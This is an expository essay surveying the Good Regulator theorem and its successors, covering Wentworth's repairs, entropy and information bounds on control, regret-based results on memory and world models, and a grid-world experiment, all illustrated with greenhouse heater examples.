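The input affects expected utility only through the posterior $P(s \mid x)$. If two inputs lead to the same posterior, every action has the same expected utility after either input, so the same actions are optimal. An optimal regulator could still respond differently to the two inputs if two actions tied for best, but Wentworth counts this as needless complexity, like Conant and Ashby's coin. The output of the simplest optimal regulator therefore depends on its input only through the posterior.

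The original greenhouse switch satisfies this theorem, since it responds to each of its two posteriors with a single action. But so does any switch whose action depends only on the reading, because each reading has its own posterior. Even the backwards switch, which heats only when the reading is not "cold", satisfies it.

A slightly different sensor makes the condition more demanding. Suppose it signals "cold" with either 5 or 6 volts, chosen at random regardless of the weather, so that the posterior is 0.53 at both voltages. With the usual losses, the best policy is to heat at either voltage, and a plain wire does so. If the loss from a frost were instead about 5.67, heating and not heating would have the same expected loss after "cold". A device that heated at 5 volts but not at 6 would then be as good as any other, but it would not be a function of the posterior, and the theorem excludes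 it for being needlessly complicated.

So the wire behaves like a regulator that calculates the posterior and then chooses an action from the posterior alone. Wentworth stresses that this is an equivalence and that the actual regulator need not carry out either step. We already knew this from comparing the wire with the greenhouse computer, so this version of the theorem supports only the as-if interpretation.

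The switch's output also carries much less than a posterior. If we replaced the sensor with a thermometer that had a hundred different readings, there might be a hundred different posteriors, but the best policy would still only turn the heater on or off. Being a function of the posterior doesn't mean that anyone can recover the posterior. (Wentworth's final version, in which a regulator must store information before it knows which task it will face, does restrict what the regulator keeps inside it.)

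### Minimizing entropy with imperfect information

Wentworth left open whether the same result holds for a regulator that minimizes entropy. Harwood (2025), in *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, proves that it does. His version also allows the outcome to be partly random even when the state and the action are fixed, and it does not need Conant and Ashby's simplifying assumption that all optimal regulators produce the same distribution of outcomes.

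Suppose that after some input the regulator takes action $r_1$ with probability $q$ and $r_2$ otherwise. Leave its responses to all other inputs as they are. Let $A$ be the overall distribution of outcomes if it always took $r_1$ after this input, and $B$ the distribution if it always took $r_2$. The actual distribution is a mixture of the two:

$$P(z) = q\,A(z) + (1-q)\,B(z).$$

Entropy is strictly concave, so a mixture of different distributions has more entropy than the average of its parts. So unless $A$ and $B$ are the same, always taking one of the two actions gives a lower entropy than randomizing. If they are the same, we can remove the randomness without raising the entropy. Either way, the simplest optimal regulator's output is a function of its input.

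The same reasoning applies to two inputs with the same posterior. A regulator that takes $r_1$ after one and $r_2$ after the other produces the same outcomes as one that can't tell the inputs apart and randomizes between the actions. Either always taking $r_1$ or always taking $r_2$ must again do at least as well.

We can check this with the sensor that signals "cold" at 5 or 6 volts. Assume that the two voltages are equally common and that the heater stays off after the other reading. The outcomes, as before, are a quiet night, a heated night and an unheated frost:

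| Heater comes on at | Entropy of the outcome |
|---|---|
| both voltages | 1.05 bits |
| 5 volts only | 1.13 bits |
| neither voltage | 0.72 bits |

Responding differently to the two voltages is worse than giving either response to both. The best action after "cold" depends on what the heater does after the other reading, but regardless of that choice, two inputs with the same posterior never need different actions.

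Harwood says that his theorem, Wentworth's expected-utility version and the original are all behavioural, not structural. They restrict how a regulator's output depends on its input, and they are compatible with any mechanism that produces that dependence. He also warns against taking the word "posterior" to imply that the regulator has beliefs. In these theorems, a posterior is a conditional probability that an observer can calculate.

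### Does the theorem cover a thermostat?

In the comments on Harwood's post, a critic asked for one practical example of a system to which the theorem applies. A room thermostat keeps the temperature at the value the user sets, without modelling or learning anything. It responds to the room's temperature, which is the outcome, while the theorem's regulator has no access to the outcome. The theorem also doesn't include a target value or time. The critic concluded that the theorem doesn't apply to any of control theory, including controllers that do use models.

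Harwood replied that the setting is a toy model and that he had no example that would meet every objection. He argued that if the same situation recurs at every time step, a regulator that minimizes entropy will keep the outcome as steady as possible. A regulator that knows the state and how the system works can predict the outcome, so it doesn't need to see it. For continuous-time systems, he pointed to the internal model principle, a separate result in control theory. He agreed that the theorem is probably useless for building thermostats, but said he cares about it because reducing entropy is one component of maximizing utility. A thermostat could achieve an average of 25°C with temperatures anywhere between −25°C and 75°C, but a better one would keep them in a narrow range. The critic answered that a worse thermostat could keep them in an equally narrow range around 40°C.

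Conant and Ashby had considered thermostats of this kind. They distinguish regulation by error from regulation by cause. In their example, a cow regulates its temperature by error when its blood cools and a centre in its brain produces more heat in response. Ordinarily it regulates by cause, sensing cold air on its skin and reacting before its blood cools. Conant and Ashby call regulation by error primitive and inferior because the regulator acts only after something has gone wrong, so the entropy of the outcome can never reach 0. They say their theorem covers both kinds.

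We can make a thermostat fit the theorem by treating the present temperature as the input and the temperature ten minutes later as the outcome. But we then learn only that the best thermostat doesn't randomize needlessly and responds the same way to readings with the same implications. The critic seems right that this would not interest anyone who builds thermostats. The result also gives us no reason to look for a model inside a thermostat.

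### How much information does a controller need?

All the theorems so far are about optimal regulators, but real systems are rarely optimal. In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000), Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd published a bound that applies to every controller, optimal or not. They treated it more fully in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* (2004).

The bound uses mutual information, which measures how much we learn about one variable, on average, by observing another. If $H(S \mid R)$ is the average entropy of the state that remains once we know the controller's action, the mutual information is

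$$I(S;R) = H(S) - H(S \mid R).$$

It is 0 if the action is independent of the state. *When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling*, a December 2025 guide to the theorem, calls such a controller blind and any other sighted. Ear plugs are blind because they muffle every sound in the same way. Noise-cancelling headphones are sighted because they produce an inverted copy of the incoming sound.

Let $B$ be the largest amount of entropy that any blind controller can remove, whatever the initial distribution of states. The theorem is that every controller satisfies

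$$H(S) - H(Z) \le B + I(S;R).$$

Each bit of information about the state therefore lets a controller remove at most one bit of entropy beyond what a blind controller could remove. Touchette and Lloyd illustrate this with a system that is either 0 or 1 and a controller that can leave it alone or flip it. If the two values are equally likely, a blind controller can't reduce the uncertainty, because they remain equally likely whether or not it flips the system. A controller that sees the value can flip every 1, so the system always ends up at 0. It needs one bit of information to remove that one bit of entropy.

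For the proof, suppose the controller has taken action $r$. This tells us something about the state, which now has the distribution $P(s \mid r)$. From this point on, the controller is just like a blind one that always takes action $r$ and happens to face that distribution. It can therefore remove at most $B$ from the entropy that is left. Averaging over all actions gives

$$H(S \mid R) - H(Z \mid R) \le B.$$

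Adding $I(S;R) = H(S) - H(S \mid R)$ to both sides makes the left-hand side $H(S) - H(Z \mid R)$. Conditioning on the action can't increase the entropy of the outcome, so $H(Z) \ge H(Z \mid R)$, and the theorem follows. $B$ has to cover every initial distribution because the distribution of $S$ given the controller's action may be very different from the one we started with.

### When the bound detects information

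If a controller removes more than $B$, its actions must carry information about the state, and the minimum amount of that information is the excess over $B$. *When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling* illustrates the effect of extra information with a game. A computer picks a string of five binary digits at random, and a player then enters a string. The computer prints 00000 if the two match and its own string otherwise. The player wants the printed string to be as predictable as possible, and may see some of the computer's digits before answering. A good strategy is to copy the digits she can see and fill in the rest with 1s.

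In this game $B$ is 1 bit. If the computer chose only between 00000 and 11111, with equal chances, a blind player could enter 11111 and get 00000 every time. With all 32 strings equally likely, the results are as follows:

| Digits seen (bits of information) | Entropy of the printed string | Entropy removed | Information the theorem guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.94 | 0.06 | none |
| 1 | 4.85 | 0.15 | none |
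| 2 | 4.64 | 0.36 | none |
| 3 | 4.11 | 0.89 | none |
| 4 | 2.83 | 2.17 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 4 |

An observer who knows only the entropies could not tell that a player with three digits had seen anything. The guarantee is correct, but the guaranteed amount can be far below the true amount.

In the original greenhouse, it detects nothing. The state, frost or no frost, has an entropy of 0.72 bits, and the outcome under the wire has an entropy of 1.05 bits, so the wire adds a third of a bit. Always heating, regardless of frost, makes the outcome certain. Yet the wire does carry information about frost. Knowing whether the heater is on reduces the entropy of frost from 0.72 to about 0.47 bits on average, so the mutual information is 0.25 bits.

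A blind policy can achieve low entropy by reliably producing an outcome that nobody wants. *Goal directed optimisation requires information*, a post from 2026, has a simpler example. Someone has to go out on an errand, with an umbrella if it rains and without one if it doesn't. If she always stays at home, she always fails, and the outcome is perfectly predictable. The Touchette–Lloyd theorem therefore gives us no reason to think that a person who is properly equipped 99 percent of the time knows anything about the weather. The post instead measures success by the KL divergence between the distribution of outcomes and a goal distribution. The resulting bound has nearly the same form, with an added correction term, and it does show that such a person has information about the weather.

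Expected utility is enough to tell us whether there is any information, since the wire scores better than any blind policy could.

Another bound gives us an amount. *Do-Divergence*, a post by Wentworth about Maxwell's demon, an imaginary creature that sorts molecules by their speed, compares the demon with one that performs the same actions equally often but without looking. The KL divergence between the two resulting distributions is at most the mutual information between the demon's actions and its observations. For the greenhouse, we can compare the wire with a heater that comes on at random on 34 percent of nights:

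| Outcome | Wire | Random heater |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet night | 0.64 | 0.528 |
| Heated night | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Unheated frost | 0.02 | 0.132 |

The divergence of the first distribution from the second is 0.12 bits. An observer who knew how often frost occurs and recorded the outcomes could therefore conclude that the heater's behaviour carries at least 0.12 bits of information about frost, which is roughly half the true amount.

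### What the information is evidence of

A wire can have this mutual information, so having it can't be evidence that a system evaluates its options. *When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling* claims only that mutual information is probably necessary for a world model, and that it is not sufficient.

Information isn't even evidence that a system does well. A player in the string game who sees all five digits and changes them all before answering has five bits of information and removes no entropy. The backwards greenhouse switch has the worst of the four policies but carries the same 0.25 bits as the correct switch, since we learn as much from a heater that comes on at the wrong times as from one that comes on at the right times.

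The amount of mutual information depends on the outside model as well as on the device. If we move the greenhouse switch to the valley where frost has a probability of 0.3, the mutual information rises from 0.25 to 0.33 bits, although the wire is unchanged. Mutual information shows only that the system's state is correlated with the weather, which is much less than the stored-model reading requires.

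In some tasks, a controller can't succeed without gathering information. Touchette and Lloyd consider chaotic systems, in which small differences grow at every step. Suppose every action available to the controller doubles the width of any small range of positions. To keep the system in a target range of fixed width, the controller must find out at each step which half of the range the system is in, and choose an action that steers that half back into the range. That takes at least one bit of information per step, so a blind controller can't do it.

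But this doesn't require a model inside the controller. Touchette and Lloyd discuss a known method for stabilizing such systems, in which the controller measures the distance from the target and adjusts one setting in proportion to it. The engineer needs to know how the system behaves near the target to choose the constant of proportionality, but the controller only has to subtract and multiply.

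## When must a system store a model of what it has seen?

The greenhouse wire responds to the sensor at once, so it doesn't need to store anything. Wentworth's last repair in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* introduces a delay. The regulator receives some data, stores part of it, and only later receives information about what the data is needed for. Wentworth's result, which he calls the Gooder Regulator theorem, is that under four conditions, whatever the regulator stores must correspond one to one with the posterior. Unlike his earlier repairs, this theorem restricts what is inside the regulator as well as what the regulator does.

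### Two rounds of data

The regulator first receives data $X$, which carry information about the state $S$ of the system. It stores a summary $M$ of $X$ and loses the rest. Then new data $Y$ arrive, and it chooses its output $R$ using only $M$ and $Y$. The outcome $Z$ depends on $S$, $R$ and $Y$, so $Y$ in effect sets the task. $Y$ carries no information about $S$, and $X$ can affect the outcome only through $S$ and $M$.

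Suppose a greenhouse has a sensor that works only at dusk. It gives one of three equally common readings, "cold", "cool" or "mild", and the probability of frost given each is 0.6, 0.4 and 0.05 respectively. At midnight the power company announces the cost of running the heater, and the controller must decide whether to turn it on. Frost without heating causes a loss of 10, as before, so heating is better whenever it costs less than 10 times the probability of frost given the reading.

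If the cost is always 3, the controller should heat after "cold" and "cool" but not after "mild". Two memory states are enough, and a relay that stays open or closed until midnight can provide them. Now suppose the cost may be either 3 or 5:

| Reading at dusk | Posterior | If heating costs 3 | If heating costs 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | 0.6 | heat | heat |
| Cool | 0.4 | heat | do not heat |
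| Mild | 0.05 | do not heat | do not heat |

Each reading now calls for a different plan, so the controller needs three memory states. If the two costs are equally likely, it loses 2.67 a night on average. A controller with only two states has to treat two of the readings alike, and loses at least 2.83 on average. The extra state raises the stored information from 0.92 to 1.58 bits.

Suppose the sensor had a fourth reading, "bitter", with a posterior of 0.7. The controller should then heat at either cost, just as it should after "cold", so the posteriors 0.6 and 0.7 can share a state. They would need separate states only if the heater might also cost something between 6 and 7. With $k$ possible costs, this controller never needs more than $k+1$ states, however many posteriors the sensor can produce.

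### The proof

Write $r_x(y)$ for the regulator's output when the first data were $x$ and the later data are $y$. The whole rule $r_x$, with an output for every $y$, is the regulator's strategy after $x$. In the greenhouse, each row of the table is one strategy. The expected utility of a regulator is

$$V = \sum_x P(x)\Big[\sum_y P(y)\sum_s P(s \mid x)\sum_z P(z \mid s, r_x(y), y)\,u(z)\Big].$$

Each bracket contains only one strategy, so we can find the best strategy for each $x$ separately. Wentworth assumes at first that each $x$ has only one best strategy.

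Suppose $x$ and $x'$ lead to the same posterior. Then their brackets define the same problem, which has only one solution, so the two strategies are equal. He used this argument for a regulator with a single input.

The converse needs an assumption about the tasks. Wentworth calls a set of tasks sufficiently rich if, for any two inputs with different posteriors, at least one value of $Y$ calls for a different output after each. Two inputs with different posteriors then have different strategies, so inputs with equal strategies must have equal posteriors. (The assumption does nearly all the work here.)

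Now bring in $M$. The regulator chooses its output from $M$ and $Y$, so if two inputs produce the same $M$, they produce the same strategy. If the regulator is optimal and the tasks are rich enough, they must also have the same posterior. $M$ therefore never merges two different posteriors. And if the regulator stores as little as it can, $M$ never separates two inputs with the same posterior, since they call for the same strategy. Putting these together,

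$$M(x) = M(x') \quad\text{if and only if}\quad P(s \mid x) = P(s \mid x') \text{ for every } s.$$

Wentworth says that $M$ is isomorphic to the posterior, meaning that the states of $M$ correspond one-to-one with the possible posteriors. Any one-to-one encoding will do.

If several strategies tie for best, a regulator could use different ones for inputs with equal posteriors, but this would take extra memory, so the requirement of minimal storage rules it out. Wentworth says working this out in full takes some effort and gives little insight. His proof also assumes each variable has finitely many values, though he thinks taking limits can remove this restriction.

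### What each condition contributes

Wentworth's four conditions are that the regulator makes optimal decisions, that it receives information in more than one batch and has to keep it until the decision, that it stores no more than optimal decisions require, and that it can face enough different tasks depending on the later data.

The delay matters because a regulator doesn't need to store what it can observe again later. If the dusk sensor still worked at midnight, the controller could read it then.

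If the controller had no reason to minimize storage, it could keep a complete recording of the sensor's signal. Any two posteriors that call for different strategies would still produce different recordings, so an observer with the outside model could work out the posterior from the recording. But different signals with the same implications for frost would also produce different recordings, so the recording would not be isomorphic to the posterior.

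A regulator with a single task usually needs to store only its decision. When heating always costs 3, the relay stores whether to heat and nothing else about the weather. But some single tasks do require storing the posterior. For example, a forecaster who must announce a probability of frost, and pays a fine proportional to the square of the error, does best to announce the posterior itself, so each posterior has a different best output. The original greenhouse, like most tasks with few possible actions, does not require storing the posterior.

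The variety could also come from something other than a power company. In the comments, one reader suggests that an agent seeking power, meaning the ability to achieve many different goals, would have to estimate how well it could do at each, and so might need a model of the world. Wentworth replies that he would expect a theorem like this to hold.

Another reader applies the theorem to neural networks, and expects training to favour networks with a component that compresses information from $X$ and stores it until the network can combine it with $Y$. Because real training data might not contain a task for every possible difference between posteriors, the reader expects the component to store whatever has mattered for performance so far. Wentworth calls this basically correct, but adds that applying the theorem to any particular network would take careful work to decide which parts of the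 network correspond to which parts of the theorem. The reader also concludes that networks trained on complex tasks will "build, remember, and use" models of their environments. The theorem supports "remember" under its conditions, but it covers "use" only in that the output depends on $M$.

Optimality is the hardest condition to meet. The two-state controller merges two posteriors and loses only 0.17 more a night than the best controller, but the theorem does not apply to it because it is not optimal.

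### A lever with three positions

The controller's memory could be a lever. "Cold" pushes it up, "cool" sets it in the middle and "mild" pushes it down. At midnight, a linkage connects the lever to the heater. If the lever is up, the heater comes on at either cost. If it is in the middle, the heater comes on only when the cost is 3, and if it is down, the heater stays off. This controller is optimal and has no unnecessary states, so its lever is isomorphic to the posterior, even though the number 0.6 does not appear anywhere on it.

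The posterior in the theorem comes from the outside model, so moving the controller to a colder valley reveals the same gap as it did for the wire. If the odds of frost are twice as high there, the three posteriors rise to 0.75, 0.57 and 0.10. The lever's positions still match them one to one, but after "cool" the controller now wrongly leaves the heater off, for an expected loss of 5.7 compared with 5 for heating.

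The isomorphism is more informative when many inputs lead to the same posterior. In the earlier example, the valley is either cold or mild, with equal probability, and the sensor is right 70 percent of the time. Ten readings can come in 1,024 sequences, but if the errors are independent, the posterior depends only on how many of the ten were "cold", so there are just 11 posteriors. Given enough tasks, an optimal regulator with minimal memory must have exactly 11 memory states for these readings, which means it stores the count but not the order. This conclusion about the inside of the regulator does not follow from the original Good Regulator theorem.

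Still, the counter stores only a count, not the probability that the valley is cold. Six "cold" readings out of ten imply a probability of 0.84. If the sensor were right 80 percent of the time, the same readings would imply 0.94 but leave the counter in the same position.

Wentworth writes that $M$ "definitely has to store exactly the posterior". A commenter on *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* objects that quite different systems can have the same best $M$, so recovering the posterior requires both $M$ and the regulator's optimal strategies. The commenter concludes that the regulator as a whole has to encode the posterior.

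The lever is an example of this, and it also shows that a few tasks are not enough even then. A greenhouse with posteriors of 0.9, 0.45 and 0.2 would need the same lever and, at costs of 3 and 5, the same linkage. But if the heater could cost anything from 0 to 10, the linkage would need a cutoff cost for each lever position, above which the heater stays off. The best cutoff is 10 times the posterior. The linkage would therefore contain the probabilities, but multiplied by the loss from a frost. An observer could extract them only if she knew that loss, because here too probabilities can be reweighted against utilities without changing the behaviour.

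On the stored-model reading, then, the lever alone partly qualifies as a model, since it keeps every distinction that the evidence supports and that matters for the tasks, but not the probabilities themselves. On the used-model reading it does not qualify at all, since the lever and linkage amount to a table with six entries. Wentworth's conditions penalise information in $M$ but not the machinery that turns $M$ and $Y$ into an output. With 11 memory states and 1,000 possible costs, the table would have 11,000 entries. A device that compared expected losses would be far smaller, but nothing in the theorem favours it.

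Wentworth seems to have seen the result as partial. He writes in the comments that it was a side project, and that he was more interested in when a regulator's model mirrors the environment's structure as well as its input-output behaviour.

### Enough is not the same as needed

An older result can look like a proof that good controllers need beliefs. Researchers in control theory and AI often describe a task with hidden states as a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. At each step the system takes an action $a$, the hidden state changes from $x$ to $x'$ with probability $T(x' \mid x, a)$, and the system receives an observation $o$ with probability $O(o \mid x')$. The posterior over hidden states, given everything that has happened so far, is called the belief state. If $b$ is the present belief state, the next one is

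$$b'(x') = \frac{O(o \mid x')\sum_x T(x' \mid x, a)\,b(x)}{\text{the same expression summed over all } x'}.$$

Edward Sondik, in a 1971 thesis, and Leslie Kaelbling, Michael Littman and Anthony Cassandra, in a 1998 paper, worked out how to control such systems using the belief state. A controller that has the belief state can discard the rest of its history and still act optimally.

This shows that the belief state is sufficient, but not that a controller needs it. The greenhouse switch acts optimally without one, and when heating always costs 3, the dusk controller can treat posteriors of 0.6 and 0.4 alike. In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) makes the same distinction and tries to prove necessity. The proofs assume low average regret instead of Wentworth's exact optimality, and they allow the system to randomize.

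### Regret as a limit on bad bets

Regret is the shortfall of a policy from the best policy for the same task. Nayebi divides it by the best policy's success rate. If the best policy succeeds with probability $V^*$ and the system succeeds with probability $V$, the regret is

$$\delta = 1 - \frac{V}{V^*}.$$

The proofs turn every prediction into a bet on whether some event will happen. Let the probability of the event be $\tfrac12 + m$ or $\tfrac12 - m$, so that $m$ measures how far the bet is from a coin flip. A system that backs the less likely side with probability $w$ has regret

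$$\delta = w \cdot \frac{4m}{1 + 2m}.$$

Suppose frost has a probability of 0.8, so that $m = 0.3$. A system that bets against frost one time in ten wins 74 percent of its bets instead of 80 percent, for a regret of 0.075. If frost had a probability of 0.51, even a system that always bet against it would have a regret of only 0.04. Low regret therefore limits mistakes on bets with a clear favourite but hardly limits them on close ones. If we count only bets where $m$ is at least some margin $\gamma$, we get

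$$w \le \frac{\delta}{c(\gamma)}, \qquad c(\gamma) = \frac{4\gamma}{1+2\gamma}.$$

Nayebi first applies this to a system that can see the state of its environment. Each bet is about how often an action will lead from one state to another. The system commits itself to "at most $k$ times in $n$ attempts" or "more than $k$ times", and then has to make the attempts. An observer who records its choices for every $k$ can find the number of successes at which it switches sides, and from this estimate the transition probability. (Other researchers had already recovered models by setting a system goals of this kind, though under stronger assumptions.) If the average regret over all these bets is at most $\bar\delta$, the average error of the estimates is at most

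$$\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\sqrt{\frac{1+2\gamma}{1-2\gamma}} + \frac{\bar\delta}{c(\gamma)},$$

plus a remainder that shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. With 10,000 attempts, a regret of 0.02 and $\gamma = 0.25$, this comes to about 0.05. With a single attempt, the bound is above 1 and so has no content. Nayebi connects this with the weakness of the original Good Regulator theorem, since trivial policies can be good enough for a task that ends after one step.

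Even perfect estimates of the transition probabilities would not determine what would have happened if the system had acted differently. Suppose the next state is 0 or 1 with equal probability, whichever of two actions the system takes. The state might copy a hidden coin toss under both actions, or one of the actions might reverse the toss. Both mechanisms give the same transition probabilities, but taking the other action would have changed the state only under the second.

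### When the state is hidden

When states are hidden, different environments can produce the same observations, so an observer can't recover the transition probabilities between those states. Nayebi instead uses tests about future observations. Each test consists of a sequence of actions and the results that count as success. For example, a test might be "leave the heater off for three nights and see whether the sensor reads 'cold' at least twice". The system bets for or against success before the actions are carried out.

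Suppose the average regret over many histories and tests is at most $\bar\delta$, and a fraction $q$ of the bets have a margin of at least $\gamma$. Then, on those bets, the system backs the wrong side with an average probability of at most

$$\frac{\bar\delta}{q\,c(\gamma)}.$$

If the regret is 0.02 and half of the bets have a margin of at least 0.25, this is 6 percent. Nayebi also requires that each side be the clear favourite often enough, because otherwise a system that always bet on the same side could have low regret.

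Nayebi describes the result as showing the need for a minimal kind of predictive world model. That seems to overstate it. The inequality is about behaviour and requires only that the system usually pick the likelier side, which takes one bit per test. Nayebi uses two environments to prove how little this behaviour reveals. In each, a hidden toss at the start determines whether all later observations will be 0 or all will be 1. The probability of 0 might be 0.6 in one environment and 0.9 in the other. The best bet on every test is the same in both, so no one could use a record of perfect bets to distinguish them.

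An observer can do better by having the system choose between the test and lotteries with known chances of winning, much like the roulette-wheel bets in Anscombe and Aumann's theorem. With $K$ evenly spaced lotteries and an average regret of $\bar\delta_K$, the resulting estimates of the probability of success have an average squared error of at most

$$2\bar\delta_K + \frac{1}{4K^2}.$$

With ten lotteries and no regret, each estimate is within 0.05 of the truth. A regret of 0.005 raises the typical error to about 0.11. With a single lottery, an estimate could be off by as much as 0.5 even without regret. Nayebi shows that an observer can also estimate the rule by which the predictions change from step to step, if that rule is fixed and linear.

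The midnight announcement in the greenhouse works like these lotteries. With a heating cost of 3, the controller must judge whether the probability of frost is above 0.3, and with a cost of 5, whether it is above 0.5. In both Wentworth's theorem and Nayebi's, more such tests let us recover more of the posterior.

### What low regret requires of memory

The estimates describe a system's choices, while Nayebi's bound on memory comes closer to describing what is inside the system. Suppose two histories end in the same observation, so the system can't tell them apart from that observation alone. Suppose also that some test is more likely than not to succeed after one history and to fail after the other, by a margin of at least $\gamma$ in each case. If the system's memory is the same after both histories, it must bet on success with the same probability after both. Its probabilities of being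 wrong in the two cases therefore add up to 1, and its average regret over the two is at least $c(\gamma)/2$.

If the memory merges such a pair, and the test at hand is one that separates them, in a fraction $q$ of cases overall, then

$$\bar\delta \ge \frac{q\,c(\gamma)}{2}.$$

Suppose success has a probability of 0.9 after one history and 0.1 after another. A system that confuses the two has an average regret of at least 0.44 on that test. If it confuses them in 5 percent of cases, its overall regret is at least 0.022. An observer who measures a lower overall regret can conclude that the system confuses them in fewer than 5 percent of cases.

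This gives an approximate version of the part of Wentworth's proof that shows $M$ never merges different posteriors. But the bound covers only posteriors on opposite sides of one half. On a fair bet about tonight's frost, merging 0.6 with 0.4 produces a regret of at least 0.17, while merging 0.6 with 0.7, or 0.4 with 0.05, produces none. A system could therefore have no regret on such bets while storing only the more likely outcome for each test. Nayebi acknowledges the general point that no theorem can show that a system must make distinctions its tasks never test.

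The other part of Wentworth's proof shows that $M$ never separates equal posteriors. Low regret doesn't imply a counterpart to this, because a system with plenty of spare memory can do well while storing any amount of irrelevant detail. Nayebi therefore also has to assume minimal memory, in a result about two systems facing the same tests. Suppose the regret of both systems can be made arbitrarily small, the tests separate every pair of histories that they should, and neither memory makes any further distinctions. Then each memory state of one system corresponds to exactly one memory state of the other. As with the lever, this correspondence doesn't determine the code, and it holds only for the histories on which the systems are tested.

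Nayebi draws broader conclusions about structure from the same bound. If the tests fall into several groups, low regret requires the memory to keep the distinctions that matter for each group, which Nayebi calls informational modularity. But the bound doesn't require a separate part for each group, since one scrambled memory that kept all the distinctions would satisfy it. If the right bet depends on a hidden condition that persists for a while, the memory must also track that condition. Nayebi compares the variable that does this to an emotion, but says the claim is about functional organization, not experience.

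In all of these results, memory means any function of the history that the system's choices depend on. A lever, a counter or a row number in a table can therefore serve as memory, and the system doesn't have to calculate probabilities.

### Acting well without knowing which world one is in

*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that has to pursue different goals in several environments, or domains. The system can see the current state and its goal, but it isn't told which domain it is in and has to infer that from experience. The controller that doesn't know whether its valley is cold or mild has a similar problem.

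Two domains can differ without requiring different memories, because one action may be good enough in both. Yamin and colleagues therefore assume a bottleneck. For some goal, every policy that is close enough to optimal in either domain reaches a certain state, at a time fixed for that domain, with probability at least $\rho$. At that state, no action is good in both domains, and choosing a bad action lowers the expected payoff by at least $g$.

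Suppose the system's expected payoff is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible for every goal in every domain. Future payoffs are discounted by a factor $\beta$ per step, and the system reaches the bottleneck at step $t$. Mistakes there cost at least $\rho\beta^t g$ times their probability, so the system can choose a bad action with probability at most

$$\eta = \frac{\varepsilon}{\rho\,\beta^t g}.$$

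The system chooses its action from its memory and its goal. If its memory had the same distribution in both domains, its actions would too, and they would have to be bad in one of them. Yamin and colleagues make this exact with total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of outcomes. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. The distance between the two distributions of memory at the bottleneck is at least

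$$1 - \eta_1 - \eta_2,$$

where $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ are the values of $\eta$ for the two domains. For example, suppose the system always reaches the bottleneck at step 4, the discount factor is 0.99 and a bad action costs 0.5. A system within 0.05 of the best payoff must then have memory distributions at least 0.79 apart. If it is only within 0.25, the bound guarantees nothing.

Yamin and colleagues, like Nayebi, contrast their theorem with the older result about belief states, because theirs requires the memory to separate the domains no matter how the system updates it. But the memory only has to separate them well enough for the system to choose the right action. One bit can be enough for two domains, and it need not describe how either of them works.

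A second theorem is about recovering those workings. It assumes that an observer can also use the memory to predict the values of a family of extra goals, each of which tests what an action will lead to at the next step, and concludes that the observer can then use the memory to approximately predict the next state. The assumption is strong, and near-optimal performance on the original goals doesn't imply it. It also leaves little to prove, because the values of the extra goals are already predictions about the next state. The proof constructs a decoder by picking, for each memory state, one history that leads to it and copying the true transition probabilities after that history. Those probabilities come from the outside model, and the memory only determines which of them the decoder returns.

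### The fork experiment

Yamin and colleagues also trained small neural networks in a grid world called ForkWorld. A corridor leads to a fork with an upper and a lower arm, and the goal is at the end of one of them. The actions "up" and "down" work as expected in the normal domain and are reversed in the swapped domain. An agent can see its position and its goal but not the domain, and nothing in the corridor reveals it. The agent can identify the domain by moving up or down at the fork and seeing which arm it enters.

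Six kinds of agent trained for 5,000 episodes each, with eight runs per kind. Some had no memory, one kind received its last three observations and the actions between them, and others used a recurrent network, which carries an internal state from step to step. Two kinds were told the domain. Yamin and colleagues then trained a simple classifier to identify the domain from each agent's internal state at the fork, and a separate network to predict the agent's next position from that state and its action:

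| Agent | Success rate | Domain identified on return visits to the fork | Errors in predicting the next position (without using memory) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.28 (0.28) |
| Last three observations | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.33 (0.47) |
| Recurrent, sees positions | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.17 (0.46) |
| Recurrent, sees positions and actions | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.28 (0.48) |
| No memory, told the domain | 1.00 | not reported | 0.00 (0.50) |
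| Recurrent, told the domain | 0.78 | not reported | 0.00 (0.52) |

Memory clearly helped, but the success rates also reflect how well the training worked. The agents without memory could have succeeded half the time by picking an arm at random, but they did much worse. Yamin and colleagues report that these agents often hesitated at the fork or went back down the corridor until time ran out. The recurrent agents that were told the domain still failed in 22 percent of cases, even though they had all the information they needed.

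The experiment also doesn't quite test the separation theorem. The theorem compares an agent with the best policy for each domain, which passes the fork only once, so the theorem applies to the first visit. On that visit, none of the agents that had to infer the domain could have known it, and the classifier did no better than chance. None of these agents could be near-optimal in the theorem's sense, because a wrong first step adds a detour that the best policy avoids. The separation on return visits shows that trained agents retain what they learn from a wrong turn, which the theorem doesn't predict.

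More successful agents did not consistently have a more detailed record of the environment, either. Among the agents that had to infer the domain, those with the last three observations succeeded most often, but using their internal state reduced the prediction errors by only 30 percent. The recurrent agents that saw only positions reached the goal less often, but using their internal state reduced the errors by 63 percent.

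## Does success at many goals force a system to encode how the world works?

A memory can distinguish a cold valley from a mild one without holding anything about how either valley works. For a system that acts, how the world works means what each action can lead to, and with what probability. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that if an agent does well enough at a varied enough set of multi-step goals, an observer can work out these probabilities, at least approximately, from the agent's policy alone. The observer doesn't need to look inside the agent or know how it was trained.

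### Goals as inputs

Richens and colleagues describe the environment as a controlled Markov process with a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, and a transition function $P_{ss'}(a)$, the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. These probabilities never change, the agent always sees which state it is in, and it can get from any state to any other through some sequence of actions.

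The agent receives a goal as an input, rather than a reward built into the process, and its policy assigns an action to every combination of a history and a goal. The simplest goals are to reach a certain state or take a certain action now, at the next step or eventually. Simple goals can form a sequence that the agent must complete in order, and the number of goals in the sequence is its depth. A composite goal contains several sequences, and the agent succeeds by completing any one of them. In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance robot can either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault.

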